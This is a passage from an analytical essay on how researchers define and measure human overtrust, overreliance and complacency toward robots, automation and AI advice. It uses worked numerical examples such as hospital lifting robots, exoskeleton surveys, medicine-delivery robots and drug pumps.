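A few months earlier, Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018) had worded the definition differently in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*. They pointed out that Lee and See had concentrated on factory automation, where too much trust might stop an assembly line but would rarely endanger the person who trusted the machine. Because robots can injure people, the article describes overtrust as accepting a risk in the belief that a robot can do something it can't, or accepting "too much risk" in the expectation that the robot will reduce it. This wording seems to come from *Conceptualizing overtrust in robots*, the 2017 chapter by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, although two entries in the article's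 reference list appear to be swapped.

Their example of the false belief is a parent who lets a child climb a jungle gym in a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, because she thinks it will protect the child from a fall. Their example of too much risk is a patient who overexerts himself because he feels the device has restored a lost ability.

The earlier wording gives no standard for how much trust is "too much." Under the later definition, a person trusts too much when they underestimate the risk.

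### A worked example with a lifting robot

Suppose a hospital patient can call a robot to lift her out of bed, or wait half an hour for a nurse who never drops anyone. Avoiding the wait is worth 15 points to her. The robot drops 2 per cent of patients, and a fall would mean a loss of 1,000 points. Her expected loss from using the robot is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 points, which is more than the 15 she gains, so waiting is the better choice.

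If she thinks the robot drops only 1 per cent of patients, she will estimate her expected loss at 10 points and call the robot. She will do the same if she correctly puts the rate at 2 per cent but thinks a fall would cost her 500 points. In both cases her mistake makes calling the robot seem like a good choice when it is a bad one, and she overtrusts the robot under the 2018 definition.

Another patient knows both figures but is in pain lying down, and would give 30 points to get up now. She calls the robot too. If it drops her, she has been unlucky but hasn't overtrusted it, because she accepted an expected loss of 20 points for a benefit of 30. The table adds two more patients, and the true expected loss is 20 points for all of them.

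| Benefit of getting up now | Chance of a fall, as she sees it | Cost of a fall, as she sees it | Expected loss, as she sees it | Calls the robot? | Overtrusts it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | no | no |
| 15 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 15 | 2% | 500 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 30 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | yes | no |
| 30 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 8 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | no | yes |

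The patient who thinks the chance of a fall is 1 per cent and sees a benefit of 30 points overtrusts the robot, but she would still call it if she knew the true risk. The patient with only 8 points to gain also overtrusts the robot, but she waits for the nurse. An observer therefore can't tell which patients overtrust the robot just from knowing which ones called it.

The "calls the robot" column assumes that patients weigh expected losses against benefits. Wagner and colleagues don't assume that people act out of rational self-interest. Their formula compares the risk with the person's aversion to it, so a very cautious patient might refuse the robot even for 30 points. Her caution would change her choice, but whether she overtrusts the robot depends only on her estimates.

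The definition is less clear about mistakes that cancel out. Suppose a robot drops 2 per cent of patients and a fall means a loss of 1,000 points, so the expected loss is 20. A patient who thinks the robot drops 1 per cent of patients and that a fall means a loss of 2,000 points also arrives at 20. If "risk" means expected loss, she doesn't misunderstand the risk and so doesn't overtrust the robot, though she thinks it half as likely to drop her as it is. Once a doctor tells her the true loss from a fall, her estimate changes to 10 and she does overtrust the robot. This is odd, because her opinion of the robot hasn't changed.

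A patient may also have no estimate of the risk because she never thinks about falling. Wagner and colleagues accept that people may not recognize all the risks of a decision. Treating her as having put the chance of falling at zero would imply that anyone who thinks about something else while using a robot overtrusts it.

### Is a misjudged loss a mistake about the robot?

The patient who rates the harm of a fall at 500 points is right about how often the robot drops people but misjudges what a hard floor would do to her hip. She would make the same mistake if a nurse were lifting her. It therefore seems strange to say that she trusts the robot too much, and under Lee and See's capability account she doesn't.

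The trust fall supports this objection. Wagner and colleagues treat the grass and the rusty nails as part of the situation, separate from the partner. Someone who fails to notice the nails may lean back when she shouldn't, but she hasn't overrated her partner. Their definition of trust makes the problem worse because it describes a belief about what the other party will do, and a person can be right about that without knowing how much she would lose.

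A defender of the 2018 definition could reply that people trust a robot for a particular job, and that how reliable it needs to be depends on how much they would lose if it failed. With 15 points to gain and 1,000 to lose, calling the robot is worthwhile only if it drops fewer than 1.5 per cent of patients. If a fall lost the patient 500 points, the threshold would be 3 per cent. The robot drops 2 per cent, so the patient who underestimates the loss from a fall wrongly believes that it is reliable enough. The mistake about falls therefore produces a false belief about the robot. Wagner and colleagues' conditions are compatible with this reply, since they require only that a person think the other party "sufficiently" likely to come through and don't specify how likely that is.

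But whether the robot is reliable enough also depends on the benefit of getting up. Suppose a patient knows the robot's record and how bad a fall would be, but thinks that getting up now is worth 30 points when it is worth 15, perhaps because she wrongly expects the pain to stop. She too wrongly concludes that a robot with a 2 per cent failure rate is good enough for her. Hardly anyone would say that she overtrusts the robot, and under the 2018 definition she doesn't, but she would if falsely believing that the robot is reliable enough counted as overtrust.

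The defender's better reply is that the size of the loss often depends on the robot. A lifting robot that lowers the patient slowly when its motor fails does less harm than one that lets go. A patient who thinks she has the first kind when she has the second underestimates her loss because she is wrong about the machine. In Borenstein and colleagues' survey, one parent worried that an exoskeleton might itself injure her daughter in a fall. A person needs to know more about a heavier frame to judge how bad a fall would be.

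With this reply, the part of the definition about loss still works in cases where the harm depends on how the robot fails, but not in the case of the hard floor. The distinction matters to a hospital that wants to prevent injuries, because telling patients the robot's failure rate won't protect a patient who already knows it and thinks falls are harmless.

### Trust when nothing is at stake

Suppose a hotel guest passes the time by asking a lobby robot to guess which card she has drawn. She thinks it guesses right nine times in ten, but it is right only six times in ten. She overtrusts it by 30 percentage points under the capability account, but not under the risk account, because a wrong guess doesn't harm her and so there is no risk for her to misunderstand.

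Wagner and colleagues go further and set a minimum loss below which they don't think a situation calls for trust. They reason that small risks have little influence on people's decisions. Wagner and Arkin apply the same idea to a case where a person gets 13 points if she relies on her partner and he cooperates, 6 if he doesn't, and 6 if she doesn't rely on him. She can't do worse by relying on him, so she doesn't need to trust him. They chose the minimum loss for these tests arbitrarily and expected the right level to vary by domain.

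To test whether other people judge trust by the same conditions, Wagner and colleagues had 128 participants read short stories in which two characters, Alice and Bob, made investments, found their way out of places or hired each other. The participants said whether each character's choice showed trust. When the story met the conditions for trust, 93 per cent of 640 responses agreed that the choice showed trust. When it didn't meet them, agreement dropped to 66 per cent of 896 responses. The paper also reports 66 per cent for just one kind of story, in which the character had no real choice, so it is hard to tell how many participants saw trust in the stories where nothing was at stake.

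Under this framework, trust also requires a choice, so a person who sees no alternative to following a robot isn't trusting it and can't be overtrusting it. This is one reason Wagner and colleagues leave open whether the people who followed a faulty robot in their evacuation experiments trusted it.

The card game shows what a minimum loss implies. If a friend offers the guest a $500 bet on the robot's next guess, the guest underestimates the risk of accepting and so now overtrusts the robot, although her opinion of it is the same as before the offer. A defender could accept this, since the word is meant to pick out people who might get hurt. But even Howard, who wrote the definition with two others, seems to use the word more broadly. Robohub's *HRI 2020 Keynote* (2020) reproduces the abstract of a talk in which she says that people's propensity to overtrust "becomes troubling" in high-risk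 activities such as healthcare. If it becomes troubling there, it presumably also exists where less is at stake. This comes from an abstract, though, and she may have been using the word loosely.

### Driving faster because the car is safer

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risk elsewhere, which is called risk compensation. Suppose a driver has a 4 in 100,000 chance of crashing on her way home. She buys a car with automatic emergency braking, which halves the chance to 2 in 100,000. She knows this, and she drives fast enough to bring the chance back up to 4 in 100,000 because she would rather be home sooner.

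Suppose a driver goes faster because her car's braking system makes her safer. If she is right about what the system does, she doesn't overtrust it under the 2018 definition. Other people may think she is unwise, but their disagreement with her is about how much risk is worth taking.

Under the earlier wording, it is less clear whether this driver overtrusts the system. She accepts more risk because she expects the system to reduce it, so the answer depends on whether the risk is "too much". Aroyo and colleagues omit "too much" when they paraphrase the earlier wording, and describe a person who engages in risky behaviour because she believes that the robot will help to reduce the risk. Their paraphrase would cover both this driver and a window cleaner who works on a higher floor because a robot is holding her safety line, even if the robot has never let go of a line.

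The driver overtrusts the system if she overestimates how much it reduces her risk. Suppose that, at her new speed, she would have an 8 in 100,000 chance of crashing without the system. She thinks the system halves this to 4 in 100,000, but it prevents only a quarter of the crashes, so her true chance is 6 in 100,000. A researcher who measured only her speed could not distinguish this case from one in which she judged the system accurately. The same difficulty arises with Borenstein and colleagues' patient who overexerts himself. If the device does support him, he may be using it reasonably.

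Speed also makes a crash worse. A driver who judges the chance of a crash correctly but forgets this underestimates her loss, and so overtrusts the system under the 2018 definition. As in the hard floor case, her mistake isn't about the system, since she misjudges the effect of speed but is right about the brakes.

Pedestrians share the danger with the driver, but defining overtrust as misjudged risk leaves unclear whose losses count. Wagner and Arkin define trust in terms of what the trusting person herself has put at risk. A driver who knows she is endangering pedestrians and doesn't care is reckless, but she hasn't misjudged the risk.

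### A survey of parents about exoskeletons

Parents who put a child in an exoskeleton risk someone else's body, though most would count an injury to the child as their own loss. In *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017) had already warned that people in hospitals might overtrust robots and rely on them too much. On 18 and 19 January 2017, Borenstein and colleagues surveyed parents of children with disabilities that affect movement, muscle control or balance. They recruited through Facebook groups for parents of children with special needs and for people interested in assistive technology. After exclusions, 97 respondents remained, of whom 72 were men and about two thirds had a master's or other advanced degree. The children were aged 1 to 22, with an average age of just under 9.

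According to Borenstein and colleagues, the best exoskeletons at the time could give only limited help with slow walking under controlled conditions. Asked in the survey what their children would try to do in one, 83 parents chose walking, 59 running, 27 climbing and 16 jumping. Running, climbing and jumping made up 102 of the 185 selections, or 55 per cent.

The survey also asked parents how much they would trust their child "to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs" while wearing an exoskeleton. About 53 per cent would typically trust the child, and 9 per cent would trust the child completely. Another 22 per cent would trust the child but had some concern, 12 per cent were somewhat concerned and 4 per cent were very concerned. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that overtrust "may be occurring", because parents seem to accept more risk than either the child's abilities or the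 machine's capabilities justify.

The answers are weak evidence for that conclusion. Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the question about stairs is about trust in the child, and they suggest that the answers reflect how parents view the child and the machine together. But a parent might trust a cautious nine-year-old to stay off the stairs, and 45 per cent of the parents described their child as more cautious than other children. The question also describes climbing stairs as risky, so parents who said they would trust the child may have understood the risk and accepted it. Wagner and colleagues cite the survey as a reason to prevent overtrust in robots, but they report that 62 per cent of parents would trust their child to handle "any risky situations", which is broader than what the parents were asked.

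The question about activities has a similar problem. It asks what a child would try to do, so a parent who chose "climb" may have been predicting that the child would do something dangerous. One parent wrote that the exoskeleton might give her daughter "false confidence" and that the girl might hurt herself running or climbing. This parent expected her daughter to overtrust the exoskeleton and worried about it.

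The sample raises doubts too. Three quarters of the parents said their child had already used an exoskeleton, a surprisingly high share given that the article describes access to the machines as expensive. The survey was anonymous, and Borenstein and colleagues could not rule out that some people had filled it in more than once. Even if every answer was genuine, the respondents were well educated and comfortable with technology, so they may not be typical of parents whose children have movement disabilities.

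The survey did not collect parents' estimates of the chance of a failure and the harm it would do, which the 2018 definition depends on. Most parents mentioned falls or injuries in their written answers, so many had some harm in mind, but a parent worried about falls could have been thinking of a bruise or a broken leg. Researchers could measure overtrust more directly by asking parents how many times a child would fall in a hundred climbs in a particular exoskeleton and how serious the injuries would be, then comparing the answers with test results. If a parent expected five falls and a few bruises, but testing had found twenty falls and some broken bones, she would be overtrusting the exoskeleton under the 2018 definition, even if she never let her child use it on stairs.

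## Overtrust as misplaced reliance

A researcher who applies the capability and risk accounts has to find out what a person thinks of a robot, and the person may never have thought about it. Ullrich and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a working definition based on behaviour, in which overtrust occurs when a person "seemingly trusts—or at least uses—a system beyond its actual capabilities". A driver who takes her hands off the wheel overtrusts her car if it can't handle the road by itself, whatever she would say in a questionnaire.

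They point out that people express trust all the time without reflecting on it, for example when they buy something at a bakery, take a medicine or board a plane. If a researcher asks a passenger how much she trusts the airline, she may make up an opinion on the spot that played no part in her decision to fly.

But the same behaviour can have other causes. A driver who carries on when a red warning light comes on may be used to the light. Ullrich and colleagues think one could argue endlessly about whether a particular act shows trust or is just "mindless", so they treat the decision to use a system as a proxy for trust. Their pet-feeding experiment, for example, recorded whether participants chose to check on the robot. They also link overtrust to wishful thinking.

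The definition can therefore be read in two ways. If use is only a proxy, the driver who ignores the light out of habit doesn't overtrust her car, and a researcher who says she does has made a measurement error. If using a system beyond its capabilities is enough for overtrust, as "or at least uses" suggests, she does overtrust it.

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on AI systems and on methods for explaining their decisions. It defines overtrust purely as behaviour. A person overtrusts a system when she relies on it even though doing so is wrong. The opposite failure is disuse. According to the survey, people would ideally rely on a system only when it is correct.

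Visser and colleagues' ideal is stricter than Ullrich and colleagues' definition. The guide robot fails on only one trip in 100 through clear corridors. A visitor who follows it on that trip isn't using it beyond its capabilities, because it does this job very well. But by Visser and colleagues' ideal, she shouldn't have followed it, because the robot is wrong on that trip.

### A wrong diagnosis and a wrong choice of action

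Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, drew the distinction between diagnosis and action that he later developed with Itoh. A driver overtrusts an assistance system if she wrongly concludes that it is trustworthy, and overrelies on it if she decides to rely on it because of that mistake.

Inagaki (2010), in *Safety and Peace of Mind in Human-Machine Collaborations*, objects to the idea that people should not rely on machines at all. He argues that relying on something trustworthy is reasonable and a legitimate way to reduce one's workload. A pilot is not overreliant just because she leaves hours of cruising to a good autopilot.

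Inagaki's 2011 framework has two axes for overtrust and two for overreliance. The version he published with Itoh in 2013 has three for each. Its three axes for overtrust are the dimension of trust, the target object and the chances of observation.

The dimension of trust is the quality that the person overrates, as in Liu and Hiraoka's four kinds of overtrust. *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving* (Inagaki, 2016) illustrates each dimension with a driving example. A driver overrates purpose if she sees that her adaptive cruise control isn't slowing down for a car that is cutting in and assumes it must have a good reason. Inagaki also includes foundation, or conformity with natural laws and social order. A driver overrates foundation if she assumes that her cruise control obeys traffic rules, when in fact it can follow the car in front into a traffic jam and leave her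 stuck in the middle of an intersection. In 2011 he had left foundation out of his types of overtrust because driver assistance systems usually satisfied it.

The target object is what the person overtrusts. For example, a nurse may overtrust a medicine robot as a whole or just its label scanner.

The chances of observation are how often a person can see the system work. A driver sees her adaptive cruise control work every day, so she can easily form an idea of what it does. It may still surprise her in a traffic situation that looks familiar but differs in some important way. She may never see her emergency brakes work and know about them only from the car dealer. Inagaki thinks this makes it harder for her to trust them, though he accepts that people sometimes trust things without any concrete evidence.

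Cases of overreliance differ in the type of action, the benefit the person expects from relying on the system, and the time left for the human to intervene. The type of action is the way the person relies on the machine. A nurse, for example, might hand a whole task over to a robot, or do the task with it and skip a check. The benefit of cruise control is that a driver can stretch her legs or concentrate on finding her way, and she usually has time to take over if the car doesn't slow down as she expected.

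Inagaki used these axes to question a decision in Japan to limit emergency braking systems to reducing the damage from a collision, not preventing it. The systems of the time tightened the seat belt and sounded a warning, then braked if the driver was late to do so. Regulators feared that if the systems could prevent collisions, drivers would expect the car to save them and stop paying attention. Inagaki replied that even a driver who overtrusts such a system has little reason to rely on it. It works for only a few seconds, too short for her to do anything useful with the attention she saves, and if it fails she has no time to step in. He thought she would not risk her life by relying on it.

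Inagaki's argument is plausible for the seconds before a crash, but a driver can also benefit earlier. If she believes the brakes will always stop the car in time, she can read messages for the whole journey. That benefit is much larger than Inagaki allows, though the risk to her life is the same. He offers no data on what drivers did, and in 2010 he had said more cautiously that the question needed careful study.

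### Four nurses and a medicine robot

Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicines and scans each label to check that the drug is meant for the patient. It reads printed box labels almost perfectly but misreads one in ten handwritten syringe labels. A nurse can check a syringe in ten seconds, and a wrong injection could kill someone, so she should always check syringes and can leave the boxes to the robot.

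Anna thinks the scanner reads syringes as well as boxes, and she injects the drug without looking at the label. She both overtrusts the robot and overrelies on it. Ullrich and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a driver in China crashed his Tesla into a car parked near the guardrail. He admitted that he had not been concentrating on the traffic because he assumed the car would identify dangers and react. He thought he had bought a self-driving car, but it was only partly automated. Researchers seldom have such direct evidence of what a driver believed, though a driver who has just crashed has a motive to blame the car.

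Beth has the same false belief about the scanner but checks every syringe because the ward's rules require it. She overtrusts the robot without overrelying on it. Inagaki expects the same of drivers who overestimate their emergency brakes but still watch the road. If the ward drops the rule, Beth will probably start to behave like Anna.

Carla knows that the scanner gets one syringe in ten wrong. She skips the check anyway, because she has spent years on a ward that used only boxes and no longer thinks about labels when the robot arrives. She overrelies on the robot without overtrusting it. Ullrich and colleagues mention Tesla drivers who posted videos of themselves playing games or sleeping at the wheel and ignored the car's warnings to put their hands back on the wheel. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the wish for rewards from an audience may have overcome the drivers' hesitation. Some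 of these drivers may resemble Carla, since a driver who hesitates is presumably aware of some danger.

Dana knows about the scanner's weakness, so she checks the syringes and leaves the boxes to the robot. She relies on the robot for most of her work, but she neither overtrusts it nor overrelies on it.

Carla's case doesn't fit Inagaki's 2011 definition, which requires overreliance to result from overtrust. His 2010 paper is less consistent. In one passage, he writes that people should not rely on something that doesn't deserve trust, which would include Carla. He later writes that the problem is reliance based on overtrust, which would exclude her. Liu and Hiraoka's account also excludes her, because they treat reliance as the behavioural manifestation of trust. But she is as likely as Anna to inject the wrong drug, so a hospital has good reason to use a definition of overreliance that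 includes both.

### Acting on an alarm and staying passive when it is silent

People can also overrely on a machine by doing nothing because no alarm has sounded. Meyer contrasts reliance in this narrow sense with compliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Inagaki uses this distinction to relate overtrust to overreliance in the case of alarms. If someone wrongly assumes that the system will always sound an alarm when something is wrong, she overtrusts it, and if she does nothing as a result, she overrelies on it.

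Whether a person should act on a system's alarms and whether she should rely on its silence are separate questions. Suppose that a strap on a lifting robot is loose before 20 of every 1,000 lifts, and that the patient falls unless a nurse notices and fastens it. A sensor sounds an alarm for 19 of the 20 loose straps, but also for 98 of the 980 that are properly fastened, so only 19 of its 117 alarms, or 16 per cent, are correct. If a fall counts as a loss of 1,000 points and checking the strap as a loss of 5, the expected loss from ignoring an alarm is about 162 points. The nurse should therefore check the strap every time the alarm sounds, even though it is usually wrong. When the alarm is silent, the strap is loose in only 1 lift in 883, and the expected loss from not checking is about 1 point, so she can go ahead without checking.

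Now suppose that the sensor gets dirty and detects only 10 of the 20 loose straps. She should still act on its alarms, since 10 in 108 are correct and she would lose 93 points on average by ignoring one. But 10 of the 892 lifts without an alarm now have a loose strap, so she would lose about 11 points on average by not checking. She should now check the strap even when there is no alarm. If she doesn't, she overrelies on the sensor in Meyer's sense, although she is right to comply with it.

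Some experimental evidence suggests that people don't adjust their responses to warnings as well as they should. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adapted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the other information participants were judging. The article suggests that compliance and reliance may be two dimensions of users' trust, whereas Meyer's later paper describes them as two forms of response. Under either description, a single score for a nurse's trust in the strap sensor would not show whether she responds to its alarms, its silence or both.

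### Overreliance on AI systems

Research on AI systems generally treats overreliance as behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) say in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that researchers commonly define it as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when that is undesirable. One example they give is a programmer who accepts code with security flaws from a large language model. They also cite Schemmer and colleagues, who insist that reliance is an action, not a feeling or an attitude.

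They nevertheless describe overreliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust, as Inagaki does. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept, like Lee and See, that people also rely on systems for reasons other than trust. Someone who accepts unsafe code because she has a deadline in ten minutes has adopted a wrong output, but may not trust the system at all.

The paper also uses a different standard when it counts reported incidents. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in a database of AI incidents, looking for cases where people relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. This standard concerns how the person relied on the system, regardless of whether its output was right. A programmer who accepts sound code without reading it overrelies by this standard but not by the common definition. If she tests some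 code thoroughly but misses an obscure flaw, she overrelies only by the common definition.

### How researchers score appropriate reliance

In a typical experiment, a participant answers a question, sees an AI system's advice and gives a final answer. The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, which is how often her final answer matches the advice. But agreement is a poor measure if she would have given the same answer anyway. Other studies therefore use the switch fraction, which is how often participants change their initial answer to the system's.

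For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If a nurse estimates that a patient weighs 60 kg, a robot estimates 80 kg and she settles on 75 kg, she has moved 15 kg of the 20 kg towards the robot's estimate. The weight of advice is therefore 15/20, or 0.75.

These measures are hard to apply to a guide robot. A visitor who follows one hasn't first said which way she would have gone, so an observer can't tell whether the robot changed her mind. Ibrahim and colleagues describe similar problems with language models. A user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or keep one paragraph of its draft and rewrite the rest. They suggest comparing the user's draft with the final text, or planting errors in the output and recording how often people accept them.

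None of these measures shows whether the reliance was appropriate. To find out, a researcher has to look at responses to good and bad advice separately. Suppose a robot gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. One nurse follows all 100. Another follows 64 of the right ones and rejects 16 of the wrong ones. The table shows their scores.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Appropriate responses in total |
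|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Follows selectively | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |

Some studies add the two kinds of appropriate response together, which gives both nurses a total of 80. Others use a ratio, and Schemmer and colleagues keep the two figures separate. Keeping them separate works best in this example because it shows that one nurse never resists bad advice while the other often ignores good advice.

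Another approach is to ask whether people do better with the system than without it. If the nurse who follows all of the robot's advice would have got 70 answers right by herself, the robot has helped her, since she now gets 80 right. But a researcher who looked only at this improvement would miss that she accepted all 20 of the robot's mistakes.

Many questions that people ask language models have no correct answer, so Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome. A person relies appropriately if she relies on the system and gets the outcome she wanted, and overrelies if she relies on it and doesn't get that outcome. She underrelies if she doesn't rely on the system and misses an outcome that only relying on it would have given her. The outcome of career advice may not be clear for weeks.

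These definitions are lopsided because an observer has to ask what would have happened if someone had relied on the system to find that she underrelied, but doesn't have to ask what would have happened if she hadn't to find that she overrelied. Suppose a visitor follows a guide robot to a blocked exit and every other exit is blocked too. She has overrelied on the robot by these definitions, although no other choice would have saved her. An easy repair would be to add the condition that she would have done better without the system. Even then, observers would be judging her by an outcome she could not foresee.

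### Judging reliance by the alternatives

Decision theory offers a way to judge reliance by what a person could expect when she made her choice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite models by Guo and colleagues and by Wang, Lu and Yin. In such models, reliance depends on how likely the person thinks the system is to be right, how likely she thinks she is to be right, and what she stands to gain or lose. These beliefs help explain her choice, and an observer can work out what she should do by repeating the calculation with the true probabilities and payoffs.

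The guide robot succeeds on 60 per cent of its trips through smoke. Suppose a caretaker would find the way out by himself 95 per cent of the time and a visitor 40 per cent. If a failure is equally bad whoever chooses the route, the caretaker should ignore the robot and the visitor should follow it. If both follow it, only the caretaker overrelies on it, and his chance of getting out falls by 35 percentage points. The robot's capability is the same for both people, so Lee and See's diagram can't distinguish the two cases.

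This approach can also distinguish relying too often from relying at the wrong times. Suppose a light on the robot flickers during 25 of every 100 trips through smoke. The robot succeeds on only 5 of those trips, but on 55 of the 75 trips when the light is steady. The visitor succeeds on 40 per cent of trips by herself, whether or not the light flickers. The table shows how well she can expect to do over 100 trips.

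| When the visitor follows the robot | Trips on which she follows it | Trips on which she gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | 60 |
| Never | 0 | 40 |
| Only when the light is steady | 75 | 65 |
| On 75 trips chosen at random | 75 | 55 |

Her best strategy is to follow the robot when the light is steady and find her own way when it flickers. If she always follows the robot, she relies on it on 25 trips too many and succeeds on 5 fewer trips. If she follows it on 75 trips chosen at random, she relies on it as often as she should but succeeds even less often. An experimenter who only counted how often she followed the robot, as Jensen and colleagues counted delegated images, would find nothing wrong with this random reliance.

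A general warning about the robot wouldn't help her much, because she might then also follow it less often when the light is steady. Visser and colleagues similarly argue that lowering trust would reduce overtrust but also reduce reliance overall, so people need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on a system. They propose treating distrust as separate from trust, so that a person can have a lot of both, as the visitor would if she followed the robot confidently but kept checking the light. They admit that little empirical work supports this distinction.

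The calculation requires figures that an experimenter can control but a hospital rarely has. It also depends on what the visitor knows. If nobody has told her what the light means and she has had no chance to learn, following the robot every time is her best option, and calling that overreliance would be unfair.

### Following for lack of an alternative

Reliance is usually easier to observe than trust. The exception is reliance in Meyer's narrow sense, since a nurse who does nothing because the alarm is silent looks just like one who has forgotten about the patient.

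It is much harder to say why someone relied on a machine. Suppose three visitors follow the guide robot into the smoke. The first thinks it never makes a mistake, the second doubts it but can't see any other way out, and the third is following the person in front of her. If the robot can't handle smoke, all three are using it beyond its capabilities, so all three overtrust it under a definition based only on use. Under Inagaki's definition, only the first visitor overtrusts it. By the decision-theoretic standard, none of them overrelies on it if their chances would be worse without it.

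The visitor who can't see another way out is the most awkward case for a purely behavioural definition of overtrust. She may be using the robot for something it can't do, but it seems wrong to say she trusts it too much when she doubts it and has nowhere else to go. Visser and colleagues' definition fits her case better if "wrong to rely" means that she had a better option. But then an observer has to know what options she could see, and a recording of her walking behind the robot may not show that.

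An experimenter could partly determine why a visitor follows a robot by changing the alternatives available to her. If she leaves the robot as soon as an exit sign lights up, she was probably following it because she had no other option. If she keeps following it, she may trust it more than the sign, or she may not have noticed the sign.

How a hospital can prevent the next accident depends on the cause. If the hospital tells Anna how often the scanner misreads syringes, she has a reason to start checking them. Carla already knows, so she might need a robot that won't release a syringe until she has confirmed the label. The visitor who doubts the guide robot needs an exit sign she can see, not a warning that the robot is unreliable in smoke.

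## How overtrust differs from complacency and automation bias

The nurse Carla injects a drug without reading the label although she knows that the scanner misreads one syringe in ten. She relies on the robot too much, even though she does not overtrust it. Aviation psychologists studied such behaviour well before anyone wrote about overtrust in robots, and they had two terms for it. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than one should. Automation bias means using an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing other information. Both often accompany overtrust, but each of the three can occur without the others.

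### Complacency as too little monitoring

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Each participant did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated monitor watched the gauges for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunction the monitor missed. For some participants, the monitor's detection rate stayed constant at either about 88 or about 56 per cent. For the others, it switched between those levels every 10 minutes.

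Participants whose monitor varied in reliability caught 82 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose monitor had constant reliability caught 33 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the monitor's reliability varied.

That last result suggests that a mistaken belief about the monitor can't be the whole explanation. Participants with nothing else to do can watch the gauges freely, but when they have two other tasks, every glance takes attention away from the tracking or the fuel. A participant could hold the same opinion of the monitor in both conditions and still watch it much less when doing the other tasks.

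People who are more inclined to trust automation can be better at detecting its failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, gave the same kinds of task to 24 non-pilots, who also completed the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire that measures a general tendency to trust automation. According to Lee and See, when reliability was constant, high scorers, whom the scale classed as potentially complacent, detected 53.4 per cent of the failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent.

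Yet Singh and colleagues also report that among high scorers, the more trusting people tended to do worse, with a correlation of −.42 between complacency score and detection rate. This is compatible with high scorers doing better overall. Their detection rates could have fallen from 70 to 35 per cent as their scores rose, for example, while low scorers averaged 19 per cent. But a relationship that reverses partway along a scale is hard to explain, and the sample was small. If half of the 24 participants counted as high scorers, a correlation of that size would turn up by chance about one time in six. Singh and colleagues call the relationship modest.

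Lee and See tentatively suggest that high scorers have an advantage because people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine. In research on trust between people, highly trusting individuals are no more gullible than others, and one study found them better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. If this explanation is right, a general readiness to trust is a poor sign of overtrust.

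In the constant condition, participants who reported high energy initially detected more failures than those who reported low energy. A person may miss a failure because they are tired, whatever they think of the automation.

### How often a person ought to look

These experiments counted missed failures. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not show complacency, because even someone who monitors perfectly will miss some. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than an optimal monitor would have. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, they add that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be bad system design.

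A hospital example shows what an optimal monitor would do. A nurse looks after several patients and an automatic drug pump. The pump develops a fault about once every ten hours, and the patient on it loses 12 points of wellbeing for every minute the fault goes unnoticed. Each look at the pump takes the nurse away from another patient, who loses 1 point. On average, a fault goes unnoticed for half the time between looks.

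| Time between looks | Cost of looking, per hour | Expected loss from faults, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The best schedule is for the nurse to check the pump every 10 minutes. A nurse who checks every 20 minutes is complacent and one who checks every 5 minutes is too suspicious of the pump, and the two schedules are equally bad overall. But a nurse who checks every 10 minutes would still miss 60 per cent of faults that cleared up by themselves after 4 minutes. An observer who counted only her misses would call her complacent, even though no other schedule would be better.

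People can also look at a signal without noticing it. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, explains that detecting a signal depends on how clearly it stands out from the background and on how much evidence the person wants before acting. If a pump indicates a fault only by a slightly dimmer light, a nurse can check it on schedule and still miss the fault. The problem is the pump's design, so telling her to be more vigilant won't help.

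The calculation needs figures that researchers rarely have outside a laboratory. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies them for a flight simulation with one automated task by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty than necessary, which is better evidence of complacency than a count of misses.

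Whether the best monitoring strategy changes with the automation's reliability, however, depends on the costs. In that model it stays the same. In the pump example it changes, and a nurse whose pump fails only once every 40 hours should look every 20 minutes. Anyone who thinks it is reasonable to watch a more reliable machine less will find less complacency in the same data.

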